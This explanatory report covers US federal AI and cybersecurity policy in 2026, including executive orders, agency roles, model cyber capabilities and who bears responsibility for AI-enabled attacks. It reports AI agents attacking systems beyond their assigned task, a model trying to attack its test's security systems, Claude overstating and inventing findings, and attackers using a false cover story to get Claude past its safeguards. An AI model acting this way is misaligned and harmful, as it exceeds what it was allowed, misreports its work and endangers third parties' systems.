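# AI policy and cybersecurity policy in the US federal government, and who should answer for AI-enabled cyber risk

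## Cybersecurity and AI policy as separate fields before 2026

Cybersecurity policy is the set of laws, orders and programmes through which a government protects computer systems from intruders. AI policy covers how companies develop, release and use artificial intelligence. In the United States the two developed mostly separately, under different agencies and presidential orders. Since spring 2026 the federal government has handled the most advanced AI models and cybersecurity largely together, which raises the question of who should answer for it when someone uses AI to break into a hospital's or bank's computers. The newer arrangements reuse the agencies from the older ones and keep their preference for voluntary cooperation.

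### A flaw, an attack and a repair

Suppose a hospital has a web page where patients look up their appointments by surname. The program behind the page builds each database request by pasting in whatever the patient typed. Someone who types database code instead of a surname can make the database run that code and return every patient's records. The flaw in the program is a vulnerability. An exploit is the text that takes advantage of the flaw, or a tool that sends such text automatically. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, in this case by making the database treat anything typed into the box as plain text.

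Programmers call this flaw SQL injection, and it is common and old. The cybersecurity-law scholar Jim Dempsey (2025) points out in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that it ranks third on the research organisation MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, although available techniques eliminate it. Fifteen weaknesses appeared on every edition of that list from 2019 to 2023.

After the software maker (the company or volunteer project that writes and maintains the program) publishes a patch, the hospital still has to install it, perhaps on machines that it cannot easily switch off. Until it does, attackers can study the patch to learn where the hole is.

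The hospital in this example is the operator, the organisation that runs the system under attack. Critical infrastructure is the US government's term for systems whose failure would seriously harm the country, which it sorts into 16 sectors. Most operators of these systems are private. Companies own most of the power plants, pipelines, banks and hospitals, while local governments run many of the water systems. The owners decide what software to buy and when to patch it, and federal agencies have no general right to do this for them. In its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), the Biden administration assumed that owners and operators would protect their own systems and that the private sector could deal with most incidents without direct federal help.

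### The federal bodies

Six parts of the government come up repeatedly. The descriptions below draw mainly on *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

| Body | Where it sits | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Runs cyber defence for most civilian federal agencies; coordinates risk assessment and security guidance across the 16 sectors |
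| National Security Agency (NSA) | Department of Defense | Collects foreign signals intelligence; oversees the security of classified and military networks; has an AI Security Center |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House | Coordinates cyber policy across agencies with a few dozen staff |
| Treasury | Cabinet department | Looks after the security of banking and finance; was not a major leader on AI policy before 2026 |
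| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department | NIST writes standards and measurement methods; CAISI evaluates AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies that train them |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce Department | Controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, which in AI has mostly meant chips and chipmaking equipment |

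CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it mostly offers advice and warnings to private companies such as power companies and software makers. Each sector also has its own lead department for day-to-day security work, which is why Treasury has a role in cybersecurity.

### Cybersecurity: partnership, and an attempt to move the burden

Because owners defend their own systems, federal policy for a long time consisted mainly of helping them. NIST wrote a voluntary cybersecurity framework for companies. Companies in the same sector formed information sharing and analysis centres, through which a bank that spots a new kind of attack can alert other banks, and the 2015 information-sharing law gave companies legal protection for passing on such warnings. Sharing is inexpensive and meets little opposition, but it does much less for a small utility with nobody on staff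 to act on the warning.

By 2023 the Biden White House had concluded that voluntary methods had brought real improvements but "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes" overall. It partly blamed the market, which often puts operators that spend heavily on security at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. The administration had already used existing powers to set cybersecurity requirements for pipelines, aviation and rail. Congress had also passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which would require operators to report serious incidents to CISA within hours, once CISA had written the detailed rules.

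The more ambitious part of the strategy concerned software companies. Kemba Walden, then acting National Cyber Director, complained that the country asked individuals, small businesses and local governments to carry much of the burden of defending everyone, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House cyber plan would hold software companies liable for attacks* (2023). Jen Easterly, who ran CISA, compared software to cars before campaigners forced manufacturers to make them safer, and argued that customers should not have to carry the whole burden of safety.

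A software maker can usually write into its contracts that it owes customers nothing if its product is insecure. The White House wanted Congress to stop makers with market power from disclaiming all liability, and to set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. It conceded that even the best security programme cannot prevent every vulnerability, so it also proposed a safe harbour, which would give legal protection to companies that follow recognised practices for secure development. When a company builds a free component into a commercial product, the company would be liable rather than the volunteer who wrote the component.

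Congress did not pass a software liability law. In February 2025 Dempsey, who favours such liability, wrote that one would normally be safe in assuming the idea was dead. The Trump administration's March 2026 cyber strategy departs from the idea, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

A more modest version took effect for a while through federal purchasing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes its history in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). In 2021 President Biden ordered NIST to write guidance on secure software development. In 2022 and 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, told agencies to collect a signed statement from each software vendor that it had followed the guidance. Days before leaving office in January 2025,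 Biden directed CISA to check the statements centrally. President Trump removed that step in June 2025, and OMB withdrew the government-wide requirement on 23 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). Agencies may still ask for the statements.

OMB called the old system of vendor statements "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The complaint has some force. Dempsey had already observed that the statements covered a vendor's working methods but not the features of the finished product, and that they used soft wording such as "to the extent practicable". But he wanted to strengthen the system by having vendors vouch that their products were free of specific, avoidable flaws like SQL injection, and by making them liable if the products were not. With neither version in force, operators and users still carried most of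 the burden that the 2023 strategy was meant to lift from them.

### AI: a reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

Federal AI policy has a shorter history than cybersecurity policy. This report starts that history with *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

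Biden aimed the order's strictest provisions at "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. One of the order's examples was a model that could automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent such use.

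Under the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for the sake of national defence, Biden told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from developers of such models. The reports had to cover:

- training runs, planned or under way, and how the company protected them from sophisticated intruders;
- who held the finished model's weights (its main parameters, and the thing a thief would want) and how the company guarded them;
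- the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the part of an adversary. Until NIST had written guidance on such testing, this meant any tests the company had run on certain dangers, including the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits.

Until Commerce set a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological data. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster with that minimum capacity would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

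Even at its strictest, Biden's order required companies only to report test results, not to delay a release until the government had seen them. Before NIST's guidance existed, a developer that had never checked whether its model could write exploits had nothing to report on that question.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The revocation ended the order's reporting duties. The administration later explained that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

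In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that tested AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) has a combative tone ("Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards"), but the duties it lists are less of a change than the tone suggests. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with cybersecurity listed as the first example. NIST had already reached similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not make the test results public or include every leading developer.

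In July 2025 the administration set out its own programme in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Most of it concerned building faster, through fewer rules, more data centres and electricity, and more exports of American technology. The White House encouraged open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". The text appears with expert comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

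The same plan acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks. The White House reasoned that because the United States led the field, the dangers in American frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time) would preview what foreign adversaries would soon have. It therefore recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with" their developers, though the plan's recommendations did not bind any company. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock (2025) welcomed this section in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency work that followed.

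### Where the two already touched

Officials had noticed the overlap well before 2026. The 2023 cybersecurity strategy briefly mentions that AI systems can act in ways their creators do not expect. Biden went much further in Executive Order 14110, which asked the agencies responsible for each sector to assess every year how AI might make critical infrastructure more vulnerable to failure and attack. It also asked Treasury for a public report on how banks should manage AI-specific cyber risks. The Defense and Homeland Security departments were to run pilot projects that used AI, such as large language models, to find and fix vulnerabilities in government software. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber use. The legal authority for this provision came from a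 national emergency over malicious cyber activity, declared in 2015.

The Trump administration kept some of these connections and added others. *Executive Order 14306* (June 2025), which also cut back Biden's software requirements, required defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to bring flaws in AI software into their existing processes for managing vulnerabilities by 1 November 2025. A month after the order, the White House's Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, led by Homeland Security with help from CAISI and the National Cyber Director. It also called for CISA to revise its guides to handling incidents so that agencies' security chiefs would consult AI officials. Morgan Peirce, a researcher at CNAS, welcomed these steps but thought them insufficient. Peirce argued that public-private partnerships had mostly shared information, when they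 needed to plan and hold exercises together before an incident.

Most of this work treated AI as another kind of software to secure or as a tool for defenders. It paid less attention to the possibility that a commercial model could find serious flaws in everyone else's software. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, was mainly responsible for testing for that possibility, while CISA, which would have to help operators cope if it happened, was in a different department.

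### Federal law at the start of 2026

In January 2026 no federal law required developers to test a model's cyber capabilities before releasing it. The most closely related statutes had other purposes. The federal computer-crime law, section 1030 of the criminal code, punishes people who break into computers. The 2022 incident-reporting act applies to operators, and only after an incident. Export controls govern what goes abroad and to whom. Biden's executive order had used the Defense Production Act to support its reporting rules, but the order had been revoked, and the act itself does not require testing.

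In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the federal approach to AI as largely voluntary. Its examples of mandatory evaluation before release came from proposed legislation, such as the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, and it listed a federal testing requirement as an option for Congress. The House Science Committee (2026), preparing for a hearing on the Action Plan on 14 January, was still asking what legislation should accompany the plan. Federal law allowed a developer to release a model that could write working exploits without first testing it for that ability.

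## What AI-enabled cyber risk consists of

AI-enabled cyber risk is the chance that AI will lead to harm to computer systems and those who depend on them. One cause is attackers misusing a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could write working exploits, and it decided not to release the model to the public because it feared such misuse. AI can also lead to a break-in without anyone intending it, or because an attacker targets the model itself. Even AI used for defense can add to the risk if it finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Different people are in a position to prevent each of these causes.

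| Risk | How the harm happens | Who could prevent it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone uses a model to attack other people's systems | The developer, by limiting access before release and blocking requests and accounts afterwards; the operator, by patching and by spotting intruders |
| Agents outside their limits | An AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers over many steps with little human direction) attacks something that nobody told it to attack | Whoever runs the agent, by isolating it beforehand and monitoring it while it works |
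| Theft or tampering | Someone copies a model, gets into it without permission or secretly alters it | The developer and the companies that host its computers, before it happens |
| Repair backlog | AI finds flaws faster than people fix them | The software maker, when writing the code and again by issuing a patch; the finder, by deciding when and whom to tell; the operator, by installing the patch |

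### People using a model to attack

The best-documented case predates the 2026 models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

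The attackers chose the targets and built software that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to do most of the remaining work. The software divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude surveyed networks, found weaknesses, broke in, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the important steps, such as moving from surveying a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

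The 80 to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work and does not measure how well Claude did it. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. All these figures come from Anthropic, which could see only the activity that ran through Claude.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, but the attackers' cover story got past that training. The company's monitoring detected the campaign only after the attacks had begun. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts and notified affected organisations. The targets also had a chance to detect the attacks, since the attackers relied mostly on standard security-testing tools. The attackers are most clearly to blame, but a state-backed group abroad has little to fear from American courts. People debating prevention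 therefore tend to focus on the developer and the operator.

### Agents acting outside their limits

An agent with a hard task and a network connection may use other people's computers to finish it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reports a similar failure in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had given agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents used it for sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened.

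In that case the institute ran the agents and had connected them to the internet, so it was best placed to prevent the harm, whoever had trained the model. In other cases the developer runs the agents, long before any customer sees the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats unauthorised actions by a model as a danger separate from misuse that exists during development as well as after release. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. A rule that took effect only at release would come too late for incidents during development.

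OpenAI also based a test on the incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence of improvement in the situation OpenAI tested, but weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought to test.

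### Theft and tampering

A trained model's weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot cut off access to a stolen copy, so it has to prevent the theft. An intruder or disloyal employee might also secretly alter a model, for example so that it overlooks certain flaws when a defender uses it.

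The public evidence here concerns precautions more than actual thefts. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra and encrypted its checkpoints, the copies saved during training, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A lesser breach has apparently happened. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a group on the chat service Discord reached the model Anthropic had withheld in April by guessing its web address from the company's naming habits and using a contractor's access. Such a breach leaves the weights with the developer, which can still cut the intruders off.

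### Flaws that people cannot fix fast enough

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld, is a general-purpose model. Its skill at hacking came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from special security training. Interpreting its results takes some care because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills.

Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6 (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). They repeated an earlier test on the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to Artificial Intelligence Pulse's 2026 summary of the work.

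The best-known figure for vulnerability discovery comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's count is not comparable with the researchers' Firefox number, because Mozilla counted separate flaws and the researchers counted successful attempts, several of which may have used the same flaw.

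Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to combine weaknesses into a complete attack. The company therefore gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare (Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*). In October 2026 it moved the existing members into its Cyber Verification Program, a wider scheme for vetted security professionals.

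One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times. The people who wrote the code made those mistakes, and anyone with enough skill could already have exploited them, but Anthropic controlled who learned of them first.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had separately used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. Of those checked, about 91% were real, and 62% were both real and as serious as the model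 had estimated.

Repair was much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted totals of 1,596 reports and 97 fixes for flaws of every severity. These were early figures. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the software maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details.

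The situation had improved only a little when the programme was almost five months old. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger at that point (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and 2,096 that Anthropic had reported without a confirmed fix, so about 9% of these had a confirmed fix. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two totals. Most of the 26,153 findings had not reached a maintainer, because a person has to check each one first. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 92% as high or critical and the maintainers 51%, so counts of serious flaws based on Claude's ratings are probably too high. There is still a real backlog, and the federal government now has a clearinghouse for such flaws, called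 Gold Eagle.

### What models can do in late 2026

The security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and took a position between the two sides. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. It found no such clear jump in the discovery of flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, got only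 one minor vulnerability from Mythos Preview, probably because earlier AI tools had already found most of the flaws.

The UK AI Security Institute provides the best independent measurements. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break through by itself.

| Range | Model | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended network | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
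| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: a network with industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a hardened network with no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones, a cyber range, has 32 steps, which the AI Security Institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which describes the first test, reports that no earlier model had finished the range and that Opus 4.6 had completed 16 steps on average. The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had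 cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Only six of the institute's tasks take a person eight hours or more. The newest models solve nearly all of them, so the institute can no longer use these tasks to measure the models' limit.

The institute published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had spent five months building the range and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest single run took the five hours given in the headline.

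Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out important limits of the test. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated defences but no security staff to notice and respond, and it was smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence that these models can cheaply take over a hardened network from a position inside it, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside or stay hidden from a competent security team. However, the institute believes the models can do more than these results show.

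OpenAI gives both GPT-6.2 models its highest cyber rating, "Critical". A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's own assessments, GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

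Outside testing produced less dramatic results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security laboratory Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The two sets of results can both be right, because "hardened" covers a wide range of defences.

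The AI capabilities available to the public depend on a model's safeguards as well as its abilities. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Because the underlying model has the dangerous skills, Fable's safety for the public depends on its safeguards.

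Such safeguards are useful but imperfect. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker can keep trying, but would also have to get past other filters and account monitoring. In June, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*).

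### Measured ability and observed harm

Tests measure what a model can do under set conditions. Harm also requires that someone direct the model at a real target, or that an agent stray to one, and that defences fail. The record of harm is much shorter than the list of test results. It includes the handful of intrusions in 2025, the Hugging Face break-in and the UK institute's own incident. In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader misuse report, which the malware index Malpedia lists under 37 group designations. A designation means Anthropic was tracking a group, which may not have broken into anything.

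Sceptics observed that no cyber catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about the longer run, because successful spies try to stay hidden and victims often cannot tell whether an intruder used AI. Developers have also kept the most capable versions behind safeguards, so the public has not yet seen what happens without those safeguards.

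### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Anthropic's researchers argued in April that attackers might have the advantage during a transition, while defenders would benefit more in the long term (daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview*). OpenAI took a similar view of the near term when it announced wider access for approved defenders in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, warning that they had less and less time to prepare.

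Defenders have advantages over attackers. A software maker can search its code for flaws before selling it, and once users install a fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. Companies can also patch their own code quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said this was faster than patching in open-source software mainly because the companies were fixing their own code and did not depend on volunteers.

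The argument that AI favors attackers starts with what happens after a flaw is discovered. An attacker needs only one usable flaw and can often find it by studying a published patch. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits, which shortens the time an attacker needs to get from a patch to a working attack. Exploits also help defenders by proving that a suspected flaw is real, but they don't help a hospital or water utility install patches faster.

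The risk depends heavily on how long defenders keep their head start. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber skill, and it has since measured a smaller gap. That measurement predates the jump to Mythos Preview, so open-weight models may take longer to match that model. Once they do, attackers will be able to run a comparable model on their own computers, where no developer can refuse a request or close an account.

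On present evidence, defenders with their own code, security staff and automatic updates probably gain more from AI than attackers do. Small operators that run old software and volunteers who maintain open-source projects are probably losing ground to attackers, at least for now. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations on 1 December to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A hospital can reduce its exposure much more easily than it can install patches that quickly.

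## Why the federal government now handles the two together

In March 2026 the Trump administration published a document on cybersecurity and a separate one on AI. In June President Trump signed an order that covered both, and in October he put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a task force on AI. Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview was probably the main cause of this change.

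### What convergence means

People who describe AI policy and cybersecurity policy as converging may have any of these in mind:

- **Shared instruments.** One order or strategy contains measures on both subjects.
- **Shared agencies.** The same officials work on both.
- **Borrowed powers.** The government pursues the aims of one policy through the powers and working methods of the other, for example by using cybersecurity agencies to learn what a new AI model can do.

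Covering AI and cybersecurity in the same executive order can change very little. Biden's 2023 order dealt with both, but it left reports on new models to the Commerce Department and most of the work on infrastructure to other departments. Giving both subjects to the same agencies matters more, because it changes whose expertise the president relies on. Using cybersecurity powers to carry out AI policy matters most for accountability, because the policy is then subject to the limits of those powers, which are strong over the government's own networks but weak over private companies.

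### March: two documents with one approach

The law firm Goodwin compared the two March documents, the *Cyber Strategy for America* and the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which overlapped only in places. In the cyber strategy, the administration promised to secure the technology behind AI, including data centres, and to use AI agents for defence and attack. In the AI framework, it encouraged Congress to strengthen the national security agencies' ability to understand and plan for the risks of frontier models. Most of the framework covered other matters, such as protecting children, respecting copyright and overriding state AI laws.

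The documents did share a preference for industry-led standards over detailed federal rules. Goodwin concluded that the government was shifting responsibility for managing both AI and cyber risks to companies. The administration still planned for AI and cybersecurity separately.

### June: one order and one memorandum

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, combined AI policy and cybersecurity policy. It gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems and Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. It also told Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary process for giving the government early access to the most capable models. Finally, it told the attorney general to prioritize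 prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which was already illegal.

The order covers both AI and cybersecurity, and it has some of the same agencies handle both. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already responsible for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but Trump assigned the new test to three bodies with cybersecurity duties and required them only to consult Commerce.

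It also relies on existing powers and creates no new ones over developers. Trump stated that nothing in the section on models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concluded that the administration was governing AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security, infrastructure and government purchasing, without building a separate system of AI regulation. AI policy is also meant to serve cybersecurity, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented AI innovation as a way "to strengthen America's cybersecurity".

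Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. It defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, the same three properties that computer-security specialists have long used to define their own field. This definition covers stealing a copy of a model but not using a working model to attack a hospital, because the attack leaves the model itself unharmed. The memorandum has separate terms for whether a system is reliable and controllable, but those also concern the government's own use of AI.

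NSPM-11 gave the NSA's AI Security Center and several other bodies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. One threat it names is malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a better model's answers. The agencies might share threat intelligence with developers, run joint red-team exercises, help to vet staff and secure data centres, and offer the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive.

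In the memorandum, Trump directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to disable an AI system that the military depends on, or change it substantially without the government's approval. The memorandum relies on a cybersecurity statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, to determine which official is in charge of which systems.

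This provision had more to do with a dispute over control than with hackers. Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Anthropic insisted in February that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which largely barred it from federal contracts. Klare lists this dispute as one reason the administration changed course, along with Mythos and evidence that advanced models were getting around the limits set for them. "Security" in the June documents therefore means both protecting computers from attackers and protecting the government from its own suppliers.

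Later in June, according to Horizon, Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. Neither the order nor the memorandum had mentioned export controls. Despite the talk of partnership, officials used a binding power to limit foreign access.

### October: the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to "determine the federal government's responsibility", in the words of a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). It is also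 meant to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

The task force also took over the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI had signed in late September. The companies promised independent audits and strong internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

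At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the September agreement. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards).

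Incident reporting is another idea taken from cybersecurity. Congress passed a reporting law for operators of critical infrastructure in 2022, and the task force is now asking AI developers for something similar. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". They did not discuss any new law or rule at the meeting, so the main risk for a company that ignored the warning would have been angering the White House.

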